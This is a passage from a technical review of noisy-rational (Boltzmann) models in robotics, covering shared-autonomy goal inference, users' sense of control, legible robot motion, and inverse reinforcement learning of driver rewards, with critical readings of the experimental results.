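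The feeding experiment in the 2017 paper was harder. A Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, held a fork near a plate with three bites of food, and people had to line the fork up with the bite they wanted. Their joystick had only two axes, so they had to switch between three modes to control all six directions of movement and rotation. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person tried each of four methods five times: direct teleoperation, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

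Success rates differed between the methods (p = 0.011). Hindsight optimisation had the highest rate, which was significantly higher than direct teleoperation's (p = 0.021) and only just significantly higher than blending's (p = 0.0498), but not significantly higher than full autonomy's. People needed 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimisation, and eight of the 22 never switched modes while using it. The blending system took 29.4 seconds on average just to reach its confidence threshold and helped for only 31% of the time. Blending was not significantly faster than direct teleoperation.

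The main reason was that people had to turn the fork to point downwards, which was the slow part, before blending started to help. In the grasping task, they could easily steer the hand close to an object, and blending then turned the hand for them.

The feeding study is also limited as evidence about goal inference, because the fork has to point down for all three bites. The robot could therefore give its most useful help without knowing which bite the person wanted. A blending system that always turned the fork down first might have closed much of the gap. The 31% figure also depends on the distance at which the designers let confidence rise above zero.

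This time people liked hindsight optimisation more than blending (p = 0.012) and ranked it higher (p = 0.006), but they still felt less in control with it. Although direct teleoperation was slow and took the most effort, on average they ranked it above both blending and full autonomy. These differences were not significant. Several disliked full autonomy because it didn't let them choose their food.

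Hindsight optimisation had trouble when the camera misjudged the position of a bite. Some people managed to correct the fork, but the robot kept pulling it back to the wrong place. The robot accounted for uncertainty about which bite the person wanted but treated the position of each bite as known.

### Working beside a person

Javdani and colleagues also tried the method on a task in which the person and the robot each used their own hands. The person had to tie a ribbon round each of four boxes in a row, and a robot called HERB had to stamp each one, but they couldn't work on the same box at once. For each box the person might be reaching for, the robot computed the lowest cost among the other boxes. It then averaged these costs over its belief about which box the person was reaching for. It therefore moved towards boxes that the person probably didn't want yet.

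The study had 28 participants, analysed data from 26 and compared three versions of the robot. The first stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The second waited until one box had a more than 50% probability of being the person's target, then committed to a different box. The third used hindsight optimisation and could change course at any time.

A collision meant that the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Collisions happened in 12 of the 26 trials with the fixed order, in 8 with the robot that committed itself, and in none with hindsight optimisation. People spent 0.46 seconds waiting with hindsight optimisation and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. But the whole job took longer with hindsight optimisation (65.9 seconds) than with the robot that committed itself (60.6) or the fixed order (58.6).

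Part of the delay came from the software. The other two versions used a more optimised motion planner, while hindsight optimisation kept recomputing its path and moved more slowly. The slower movement may also have helped prevent collisions, so better use of the belief may not explain all the avoided collisions. People gave lower ratings after trials with a collision, but the method made no significant difference to the ratings once Javdani and colleagues accounted for collisions.

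### The sense of control

In both teleoperation studies, people felt less in control when the robot helped more, but this might only be because the robot sometimes inferred the wrong goal. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) largely ruled out this explanation by using a robot with a single goal, which it knew from the start. The robot moved only when the person moved the joystick, and the joystick always set the speed. The authority weight affected only the direction.

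Twenty-four people used a robot arm to grasp a can, with the weight set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, without knowing which was in use. As the weight rose, the paths became shorter, but people agreed less with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Across all grasps, a stronger sense of control correlated with a longer path (0.52). Help can therefore reduce the feeling of control even when it is correct.

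Collier and colleagues then gave the same people a dial to set the authority weight. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of 192 trials, near 1 in about a fifth, and at 0 in 4.7%. The middle settings may not reflect a preference for moderate help, because the dial started at 0.5 in every trial and people didn't change it during the movement in two thirds of them. They may have been too busy steering.

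A robot that minimises only the time to reach a goal ignores whether the person feels in control. The 2015 version of hindsight optimisation did include a penalty for departing from the person's command. But after the approximations that made the method fast enough to run, the penalty only made the robot add its assistance to the command. Collier and colleagues suggest that robots monitor the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. This angle was larger when people felt less in control, and a robot can measure it during the task. Their participants came from a general pool, and they warn that people with disabilities may experience control differently.

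### When people adapt to the robot

Recordings of the grasping task contradict the assumption that people steer as if the robot weren't helping. Some people who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and steered only to correct it. People who preferred blending often steered against the assistance.

Both habits make the person's goal harder to infer. If the person lets the robot work, it has few commands to learn from, and if they pull the joystick back because the hand is moving too fast, they appear to be moving away from the cup they want. In one trial, the person's joystick commands opposed even the help the robot would have given if it had known the right object. Javdani and colleagues took this as a sign that their cost function didn't match how that person wanted to do the task.

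Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, replaced this assumption with a model of people who respond to the robot and may change their goal. Suppose the person is steering towards the left bottle and the robot moves towards the right one. The person switches to the robot's goal with probability A, called their adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. In the model, people guess the robot's goal from its latest move because they can't see the goal directly.

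The robot doesn't know A, so it maintains a joint belief over A and the person's goal. Suppose it starts with equal belief in A values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the robot clearly moves right and the person clearly insists on left, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each value by 1 − A. The average falls to 0.25, then to 0.17 after a second refusal.

The robot also needs a reason to give in, because when a person steers an arm through software, the robot can ignore the joystick completely and still finish the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore gave it a reward of 11 for reaching the better bottle, 10 for reaching the other one, and a penalty of 0.32 for each step on which it appeared to disagree with the person. About three such steps cancel the advantage of the better bottle, so the robot can benefit from insisting briefly but gains nothing from a long struggle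 with someone who won't switch.

They tested the model with 51 people, who each chose which of two bottles to clear from a table first. The software then treated the other bottle as the better choice. One group worked with a robot that always went for the better bottle, and another worked with the mutual-adaptation robot. As a baseline, a third group worked with a robot that inferred the person's goal and followed it, as in the work of Javdani and colleagues.

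Of the 16 people who worked with the mutual-adaptation robot, 12 switched to its bottle at least once in three trials, and nine did so in the last trial. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them changed goals. People trusted the mutual-adaptation robot more than the one that always insisted (p = 0.010). Their average trust, 3.94 out of 5, did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that followed its partner. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern of better performance and comparable trust for people moving a table with a robot and for social navigation.

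The experiment shows that many people will follow a robot's lead when the choice matters little to them. The bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and one was "better" only according to a number in the software. Someone who wants the marshmallow has a reason to insist. The model also assumes that the robot has correctly identified the best goal. If the robot is wrong, it will lead the most adaptable people away from what they want.

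The method is also hard to scale up. The bottle task had three possible moves and 520 states. Javdani and colleagues (2017) describe the method as more general than their own but intractable for continuous movement.

### Methods from 2026

Three studies from 2026 keep a belief over goals and act on it in new ways. None asked people to compare its method with hindsight optimisation or with blending based on a Boltzmann belief, so their results can't show how much the new methods improve on the older ones.

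*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of having to list the goals in advance. Its system uses a particle filter, which tracks an unknown quantity with a changing set of weighted guesses. Here, each guess is a goal, such as opening the oven. A large language model proposes goals in many parallel requests, based on a description of the scene and what the person has already done. The system stops processing proposals when it estimates that a new one would have at least a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one. It then discards goals that came up only once and sets each remaining goal's starting weight by how often it came up.

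The system then uses the joystick input to update the weight of each goal. It works out how the robot would move to achieve the goal and multiplies the weight by exp(β cos θ), where θ is the angle between that movement and the person's push. When the movement is a straight line to a distant object, this factor has the same form as the Boltzmann likelihood that Javdani and colleagues used. The comparison with Casper described earlier did not include this combination of a prior from the language model and evidence from the joystick.

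The system acts on its belief by blending. It gives no help until one goal has a weight above 0.8, and even then it sets the authority weight to only 0.1 so that the person can always override it. If the person's push points away from the movement for every goal on the list, the robot leaves them in full control. This protects people whose goal the language model didn't list, which a fixed list of goals can't do.

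Twelve people tried this system and three others: direct teleoperation, Casper, and SAPS, which blends the person's commands with those of a large pretrained robot model. Eleven preferred the new system and one preferred direct teleoperation. Participants complained that Casper kept interrupting them with wrong guesses and that SAPS often resisted their commands. When the robot had no prepared skills for a task, people did all the steering the first time, and the system wrote new skills from their example. By the third attempt, the success rate was 100%, compared with about 67% for SAPS.

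People spent less time steering than with direct teleoperation, but success rates and total times were similar. Fu and colleagues also put printed markers on the objects to rule out recognition errors. Casper takes over the whole movement, while the new system only adjusts it slightly, so the study doesn't show whether people preferred the new system for its better inference or because it intervened less.

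*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) presents BRACE, which learns the authority weight. BRACE starts with a Boltzmann belief, with β = 10 and other settings fitted to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. Before further training, this belief picked the right goal 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half. A neural network takes the whole belief and information such as the distance to obstacles, and outputs the authority weight. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the belief and the network together, so the belief also changes if it led to badly timed help. Because this training adjusts the belief partly to improve control, its β no longer simply describes how people behave.

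Twelve people tested BRACE, but only for moving a cursor past obstacles. The robot-arm tests simulated both the arms and the people. In the cursor task, people using BRACE reached 98.3% of the targets in an average of 3.3 seconds, compared with 72.1% in 8.4 seconds without help. With IDA, the best of the other methods, they reached 92.5% in 5.1 seconds. IDA steps in only when it rates the robot's action above the person's. Participants also rated BRACE best overall, although a few preferred no help. Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of the satisfaction to a display that showed the inferred goal and the current level of help.

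The closest comparison with an ordinary noisy-rational system was a version in which the belief stayed fixed after its initial fitting. It succeeded 81.5% of the time, against 94.9% for the best jointly trained version. It took 4.13 seconds per task, while a version that received no information about the goal took 3.96. If both tests used the same task, as the matching times for the full system suggest, using the fixed belief was slower than having no information about the goal. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that was right 91% of the time by the halfway point, and it suggests that the fixed version was a weak baseline.

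Farhadi and colleagues also prove, under certain assumptions, that a robot should help less when it is less certain of the goal. One assumption is that more help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. This fails when the same movement serves every goal equally, as turning the fork did in the feeding study. The robot then has no reason to help less when it is uncertain, and in that study its most useful help came when it was least certain.

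Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use a formula in place of a learned weight. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the belief, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −Σ b(g) log b(g) / log n

H measures the robot's uncertainty about the person's goal. It is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when the robot is certain. The robot plans a short stretch of movement that minimises H times the squared distance from the position the person commands, plus (1 − H) times the squared distance to the goals, weighted by the robot's belief in each goal. As the robot becomes more certain, H falls and control passes smoothly to the robot.

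The formula can give the robot's part of the cost a large weight before the robot knows which item the person wants. If the robot has narrowed six items down to two equally likely ones, H is log 2 / log 6, or 0.39, and the weight is 0.61. The belief-weighted squared distance is lowest halfway between the two items, so the robot pulls the hand towards a place where there may be nothing to pick up.

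The results were still good on average. Twenty people used a game controller to pick items from a box, while the robot inferred the goal from their gaze and the direction of movement, using bell-shaped likelihoods instead of a Boltzmann model. Picking up an item took 4.4 seconds, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two methods that set the level of help by distance. Neither of those methods used gaze, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the entropy formula and how much from gaze.

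People rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the entropy method and 5.80 with the faster of the other two, not a significant difference, even though the robot's average share of control was 0.68 with the entropy method and 0.23 with that other method. This doesn't fit easily with Collier and colleagues' finding that people feel less in control when the robot helps more. One possible reason is that Genua and colleagues explained each method and let people practise until they were comfortable, whereas Collier and colleagues hid the level of help when they measured its effect.

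## Motion that lets people read the robot's goal

In the previous two sections, robots used the Boltzmann formula to infer what a person wanted, but people also need to infer a robot's goal. When a person and a robot clear a table together, the person needs to know early which object the robot is reaching for so they can take a different one. A robot that moves legibly assumes that the person infers its goal with the same formula, and chooses a movement that should reveal that goal early.

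### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that can conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early. Both definitions draw on the idea from psychology that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently, so the most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest cost.

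For legibility, the robot needs the observer's belief partway through the movement. If the robot started at s and has reached q, the belief in goal g is

P(g | s→q) = P(g) exp(−β[C*(q→g) − C*(s→g)]) / Σ P(g′) exp(−β[C*(q→g′) − C*(s→g′)])

This is the detour rule that Dragan and Srinivasa used to infer an operator's goal. C* is again the cost of the cheapest path. The cost of the path so far cancels because it is the same for every goal. The 2013 version in effect sets β to 1.

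The legibility score of a whole path ξ averages the belief in the true goal, g*, over the duration T of the movement:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(g* | s→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is usually T − t, so early moments count most. A path scores close to 1 if the observer becomes sure of the right goal almost at once.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at (0, 0), with one cup on the right at (1, 4) and another on the left at (−1, 4). The robot is reaching for the right cup, cost is path length, β is 1, and the observer begins with a belief of 0.5 in each cup. Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the hand is 2.06 from the right cup and 2.50 from the left. The odds on the right cup are exp(0.44), or 1.55, which gives a belief of 0.61. If the hand swings out to (1.2, 2) instead, the distances are 2.01 and 2.97 and the belief is 0.72. The path through that point is about 5% longer than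 the straight one.

At constant speed, the detour raises the legibility score from 0.58 to 0.62. The gain is small because the belief starts at 0.5 on any path, and the score weights the first moments most heavily.

In this use of the formula, β describes how efficiently the observer expects the robot to move. An observer with β = 3 would assign the robot's true goal a probability of 0.79 halfway along the straight path and 0.95 at the exaggerated point. With β = 0.2 the two figures are 0.52 and 0.55, so the detour barely changes the observer's belief. A robot that assumes too high a β will act as if people are more certain of its goal than they are.

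### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The formula puts no limit on exaggeration. If the hand in the example swings out to (10, 2), its path is 4.7 times as long as the straight one, and the belief in the right cup rises to 0.88. Under the detour rule, a robot that wants the right cup is about 4 million times less likely to take this path than the direct one. For a robot that wants the left cup, the figure is about 31 million. The formula strongly favors the right cup because it only compares the two cups, but a real person might decide that the robot had broken down.

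Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), wrote an algorithm to maximise the legibility score. It starts from the most predictable path and repeatedly bends it in the direction that raises the score fastest. Their cost function was half the squared speed, added up over the movement. They proved that with this cost function and two goals, the push away from the wrong goal never falls to zero, so the path can bulge outwards without end.

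Their remedy is to maximise Legibility(ξ) only among paths that satisfy C(ξ) ≤ B, where B is a fixed limit on the cost. If a step would take the path over the limit, the algorithm moves the path back within it. They call the set of permitted paths a trust region, because they trust the observer model only for paths that aren't too surprising. As they acknowledge, the limit keeps the robot away from paths where the model fails but doesn't correct the model. The formula also doesn't determine B, so they had to look for a value in experiments with people.

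They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses. Each person watched one of seven slow, 28-second videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped the video when they felt confident which goal the dot was heading for. A wrong answer scored zero, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. One video showed the most predictable path. In the others, B was 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320.

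All the paths with a limit of 20 or more scored significantly higher than the predictable path (p ≤ 0.001), and the average was highest at 40. Scores levelled off at high limits, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to fall beyond some point. The individual answers showed that this happened because, with very high limits, people either guessed at the beginning or waited until the end, so the scores contained little information about the middle of the movement.

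In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the movement with no exaggeration, with B = 40 or with B = 320. They then named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Accuracy and confidence were both highest at B = 40. The B = 320 group, who saw the most exaggerated path, believed much more strongly than the B = 40 group that the robot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001). The observer model can't represent this belief because its formula divides all the probability between the listed goals, so the experiment is direct evidence against the model for strongly exaggerated motion.

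The value of 40 applies only to that scene and that cost function. The robot needs to exaggerate its motion more when the goals are close together. If there are three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the predictable path, since a swing to either side suggests an outer goal. If there is an obstacle, the optimiser may send the robot closer to it than people expect, because passing on that side makes the goals easier to tell apart.

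A robot arm also has an elbow and a wrist, and Dragan and Srinivasa point out that nobody knows what people expect all of these parts to do. Their earlier experiments suggested that observers differ in what they consider efficient. Even so, higher-scoring motion was easier to read in those experiments, both for a dot and for a real robot. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) later found that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people worked physically alongside a robot, and raised measures such as trust and comfort.

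The original formula also assumes that the observer sees everything. In the two-cup example, someone sitting to the right of the table would see the hand's swing as movement towards them, which is hard to judge. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) therefore projects the path and the goals onto the observer's view and calculates legibility there. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) plans for several observers who each see only part of the room. For each observer, it scores only the part of the path that observer can see. The planner can also mislead some observers by having the robot move legibly towards a decoy.

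### Learned observers and generated motion

People's expectations are hard to write down as a cost function, but a robot could learn them. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) trained a neural network to rate how strongly each point on a path suggests each goal. The method adds up the ratings along the path and turns the totals into probabilities with the same exponential formula, so it keeps the Boltzmann form while the network replaces the assumption of efficiency. The network rates one goal at a time, so it also works in scenes with more or fewer goals than the training scenes had.

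SLOT-V learned to imitate four hand-written legibility scores, including the 2013 one, with 91% to 100% accuracy on new paths in familiar scenes. But its training labels came from those scores, not from people, so this result shows only that the network can reproduce existing observer models. It needed about 10,000 labelled paths to reach 80% accuracy. If each reliable label required judgments from 80 people, labelling those paths would take about 800,000 answers, although a network can also learn from single, noisier answers.

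More recent work has focused on generating the motion. A diffusion model starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a movement like those in its training data. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, built one with a setting that ranges from −1 for ambiguous motion, through 0 for predictable motion, to 1 for highly legible motion. They label the training paths using a simplified observer that considers only the robot's current position, not how it got there. For this observer, the probability of seeing the robot at a point falls off as a bell curve around each goal, which is still the exponential of a cost, in this case squared distance.

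In simulated reaching tasks with two blocks, turning the dial changed the motion smoothly. At the most legible setting, the model did about as well as an earlier diffusion method on geometric scores. Shi and colleagues tested no human observers, so we don't know whether a person would notice the difference between settings of 0.5 and 1.

A robot doesn't need to exaggerate its motion when its goal is already obvious. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) draw an ellipse that stretches from the robot towards its goal. The robot moves legibly if another possible goal lies inside the ellipse, and efficiently if not. They trained one small network on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth, and left the main diffusion model unchanged. They too measure legibility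 geometrically, as distance from the wrong goal. In the two-cup example, that measure would reward the absurd swing to (10, 2).

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026) still used the 2013 formula to score legibility, with path length as the cost.

### Passing in a hallway

Someone who meets a robot in a hallway has little interest in its destination. They need to know on which side it will pass. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, compared these two kinds of goal with 45 people, who walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide and 5.8 m long while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot:

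- The destination version made it clear which end of the hallway the robot was heading for.
- The fixed-side version signalled a randomly chosen passing side.
- The adaptive-side version signalled the side that the person seemed less likely to take.
- The momentum version reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from the movement of both.
- The plain version only avoided collisions and made progress.

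The first three used the Boltzmann formula for the walker's belief. The momentum version used a measure of how the person and the robot rotated around each other instead of calculating a belief over goals.

People rated the momentum and adaptive-side versions most competent, at 5.75 and 5.66 out of 9. The plain and fixed-side versions both got 5.05, and the destination version came last with 4.62. People also sped up and slowed down most abruptly around the destination version. We would expect this from the formula, because the straight path to one end of a hallway already rules out the other end, so moving aside could not make the robot's destination any clearer.

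It's harder to establish whether the other versions worked by making the robot's intent clear. Participants rated how quickly and accurately they could tell where the robot was going, and their ratings didn't differ significantly between versions. The word "where" in the question may have made them think of the destination. Goyal and colleagues then used the recorded movements to measure how long before their closest approach the robot and the participant were already on course to pass at least 0.8 m apart. This time averaged 1.63 seconds with the momentum version, 1.22 with the fixed side and 1.16 with the adaptive side, compared with 0.28 for the plain version and 0.08 for the destination version.

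Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer time as a sign that people understood the robot's intended side earlier. But the measure depends on the robot's velocity as well as the person's, so a robot that moves aside early will lengthen the time even if the person notices nothing. They calculated that the robot did 23% of the work of avoiding a collision in the momentum version and 9% in the destination version, so some of the benefit may have come from the robot moving aside.

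To test the effect of distraction, a second study had another 45 people do the same task with three of the robots while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly than the undistracted group (0.96 m/s against 1.11 m/s) and reported about twice the mental demand. Their ratings of the three robots didn't differ significantly. They still moved more smoothly around the momentum version than around the plain one (p < 0.05), and with the side-signalling robots, the person and the robot again settled on a clear course earlier.

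Goyal and colleagues had predicted that legible motion would help more when people were distracted, but found no evidence for this. Their own observer model represents inattention as a low β, and in the two-cup example, lowering β from 1 to 0.2 cuts the detour's effect on the observer's belief from 0.12 to 0.03. So if legible motion helped people because they inferred the robot's intent as this model describes, distraction should have reduced the benefit. The study didn't detect that either, but with 45 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate change in either direction. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that people react to the space the robot leaves them.

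### Showing users what the robot has inferred

In shared autonomy, the robot acts on a belief about the user's goal rather than a goal of its own, and the user can't see that belief. If a tissue and a cup stand in nearly the same direction and the robot helps with a straight movement, the user can't tell which one it has inferred. They may keep steering when the robot could finish alone, or notice too late that it has inferred the wrong goal. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the robot choose movements that show the user which goal it has inferred.

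The robot first infers the goal from the joystick with the Boltzmann model, in which the reward for a push is the progress it makes towards the goal, minus a small cost for effort. It then applies the same model to its own possible actions. The legibility of an action a, if g* is the inferred goal, is

L(a) = log P(a | g*) − log max P(a | g)

where the maximum is over all the other goals. L is high if a user who wanted g* would be much more likely to push that way than a user who wanted anything else. The robot picks the action with the highest value of λL(a) − d(a), where d(a) is the distance to g* that would remain afterwards and λ sets the importance of legibility. The 2013 score covers a whole path, whereas this one covers a single step, so the robot can recalculate it 30 times a second as the user steers.

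With two goals that are far away compared with the length of a step, the best direction has a simple form. Let u* be an arrow of length 1 that points from the hand to the inferred goal, and u′ one that points to the other goal. The robot should move in the direction

u* + λβ(u* − u′)

This is the direct route plus a push away from the wrong goal. Only the product of λ and β matters, so a robot that assumes a higher β exaggerates more at the same λ. If one object is directly behind the other, the two arrows are identical and the method adds no push.

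Liu and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with 20 people, who steered a disc across a screen towards one of two objects. The objects were only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. If β was 1, the formula above gives a tilt in the robot's first movement of about 10 degrees at λ = 5 and 20 degrees at λ = 10. Each person did five trials at each of these settings and five with standard assistance, where λ = 0. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and asked the person whether the robot had understood them and which object it had inferred.

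With standard assistance, people correctly named the robot's inferred goal in 54% of trials, barely better than a coin toss. With legible motion, they were right in 96% of trials at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 10. They thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials with standard assistance, compared with 96% and 99%, respectively, at the two legible settings. They also used the joystick significantly less with legible motion. They rated how well they had worked with the robot at about 7 out of 10 at both settings, up from 4.25, although some people found the motion at λ = 10 too assertive.

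The question about the inferred goal is weak because participants already knew their own goal. Someone who felt that the robot was cooperating could name that goal without comparing the two objects, and would be right whenever the robot had inferred it correctly. The increase from 54% to 96% is too large to ignore, but it doesn't show how people arrived at their answers.

Fifteen other people then used a real robot arm to reach one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with λ at 0 or 1. Average joystick input fell by 27% with legible motion (p = 0.004), while average time rose by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds (p < 0.001). Because people steered less strongly but for longer, their total input fell by roughly 18%. They also rated the robot as more intuitive, at 8.25 out of 10 with legible motion and 5.08 without it.

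Liu and colleagues didn't stop the arm mid-movement to ask which box people thought it had inferred, because doing so raised safety concerns. The lower effort fits their explanation that people recognised the right goal and let the robot take over. But the effort could also have been lower because the robot steered more decisively and left people less to do.

Neither experiment tested what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should make the mistake easier to see, but the robot also takes more control as its confidence rises and it gets closer to the goal. Liu and colleagues warn that the user could then find the wrong belief harder to ignore. The outcome depends on whether people act on what they see, and an earlier study of a robot working by itself suggests they don't always.

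Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. The robot headed for the right hole in 75% of trials for some people and in 25% for others. Its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. People could push the arm to correct it, and they believed it was learning from them.

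Wang and colleagues found that people withheld necessary corrections more often from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and gave more unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). They had expected people to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes. With both legible and predictable motion, people were more sensitive to poor behaviour by the competent robot. People's responses to a movement therefore depended on the robot's record as well as the movement itself, whereas the legibility formula includes only the movement and the list of goals.

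### Do people read motion by the formula?

A robot can use the formula to plan helpful motion even if people don't read motion the way the formula assumes. In the two-cup example, swinging to the right makes the path to the left cup a longer detour. It also brings the hand closer to the right cup than to the left and points it well to the right. An observer who simply picks the nearest object, or the one the hand is pointing at, would also guess correctly. Better guesses after legible motion therefore don't show that people compare how efficient the motion would be for each goal.

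In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) tested the observer models more directly. Researchers had usually compared their own method's best path with an ordinary one. Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed eight arm movements by hand, including one meant to confuse, and filmed each up to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way. They showed the clips to 640 people, about 80 for each movement, who had to guess which of three objects the robot was reaching for. They then scored the same clips with ten legibility measures from six earlier papers and compared the scores with the share of correct guesses.

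The correlations were mostly around 0.5 in size, and some were negative. The 2013 score did about as well as the others. Even this moderate agreement may overstate how good the models are. People generally guess better as they see more of a movement, so any score that rises along the path will correlate with their guesses to some extent. The scores with negative correlations included a penalty for path length, which also grows as the clip gets longer.

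In a second test, 102 people watched half of each of two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle changed how often they guessed correctly, but the 2013 score cannot reflect this effect. The score also correlated negatively with people's guesses, because it was higher for the straight movement but people found the other one easier to read. With only two movements, the sign of the correlation depends on a single comparison.

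The score that Wallkotter and colleagues recommend in the end combines the angle between the hand's movement and the direction of the goal with the hand's speed and its distance from the goal. It doesn't model an observer's reasoning. A similarly simple rule did almost as well as the full model in Baker and colleagues' maze experiments. In open space, a direction rule and the Boltzmann observer lead to similar movements, so the experiments with dots and tabletops can't easily distinguish them. They differ when an obstacle forces the robot to point away from its goal. People in the maze experiments took the walls into account, which the Boltzmann observer also does but a pure direction rule can't.

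## Predicting other drivers and planning around their responses

An autonomous car merging into a busy lane needs to predict what the driver behind the gap will do, which depends partly on what the car does. The driver may brake if the car edges over, but has no reason to if it waits. Engineers have applied the noisy-rational model to this problem by fitting a reward function to recorded driving. The car then uses that function to predict how a driver would respond to each of its possible plans.

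### A driver's reward

On a highway everyone is heading roughly the same way, so drivers differ less in their goals than in how they trade speed against comfort and risk. Researchers usually write the reward of a path as a weighted sum of features:

R(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …

Each feature f is a number calculated from the path, and its weight θ measures how much the driver cares about it.

*Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) uses five features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit, heading along the road, and closeness to another car. It measures closeness with a bell-shaped function stretched along the other car's heading, so being 5 m behind that car is penalized more than being 5 m to its side.

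Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure risk by time instead. The risk from the car in front is exp(−h), where h is how many seconds the driver would take to reach that car's present position, so the risk is 0.37 at one second and 0.14 at two. Their other features include speed, acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes), risk from the car behind, and the total braking that the driver's move forces on other people. They fix the weight of a collision at −10 because their models were less accurate when they learned it.

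The other weights come from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes. The computer looks for the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. With β at 1, the slope of a recorded path's log-probability with respect to one weight is

f(recorded path) − Σ P(ξ) f(ξ)

The computer subtracts the score the model expects on a feature from the driver's score. It raises the feature's weight if the difference is positive, lowers it if the difference is negative, and repeats.

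Suppose a driver behind a truck can stay there or overtake, and chooses to overtake. Staying scores 0.6 for speed and 0 for discomfort, while overtaking scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for discomfort. With both weights at zero, the model gives each option a probability of 0.5, so the expected scores are 0.75 for speed and 0.2 for discomfort. Subtracting these from the scores for overtaking gives the slopes of the log-likelihood, which are 0.15 for speed and 0.2 for discomfort. Following these slopes would raise both weights, as if the driver liked discomfort.

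A second recording corrects this. The driver is behind a faster truck and stays there. Staying scores 0.85 for speed and 0 for discomfort, while overtaking again scores 0.9 and 0.4. Together, the two recordings give a slope of 0.125 for speed and zero for discomfort. Once the weight on speed is positive, the model predicts too much overtaking, so the weight on discomfort becomes negative.

A perfect chooser could have made both of these choices, so the fitted weights would grow without limit, which has the same effect as raising β to infinity. Huang and colleagues prevent this with a small penalty on the squared weights. The fitted weights are smaller for noisier drivers, so *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) can fix β at 1 without losing anything.

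### Handling continuous paths

The sum in the slope runs over every path the driver could have taken, and a car can follow infinitely many. Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a local approximation that Levine and Koltun published in 2012. Like the approximation that Dragan and Srinivasa used for robot arms, it replaces the cost with a quadratic bowl. But it centres the bowl on the path the driver took, not on the cheapest path, so the slope of the cost there need not be zero. The fit then minimises

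gᵀH⁻¹g − log |H|

added up over the recordings. Here g is the slope of the cost at the recorded path and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term is small if no slight change would have improved the path much, and the second is low if most changes would have made it considerably worse.

An example with a single number shows what this does. Let x be a driver's distance from the middle of the lane in metres, and let the cost be ½θx². Then g is θx, H is θ, and the expression becomes θx² − log θ, which is lowest at θ = 1/x². A driver who is typically half a metre off centre gets a weight of 4, and one who is typically a quarter of a metre off gets 16. We can't tell from the weight whether the first driver cares less about the lane or steers less precisely.

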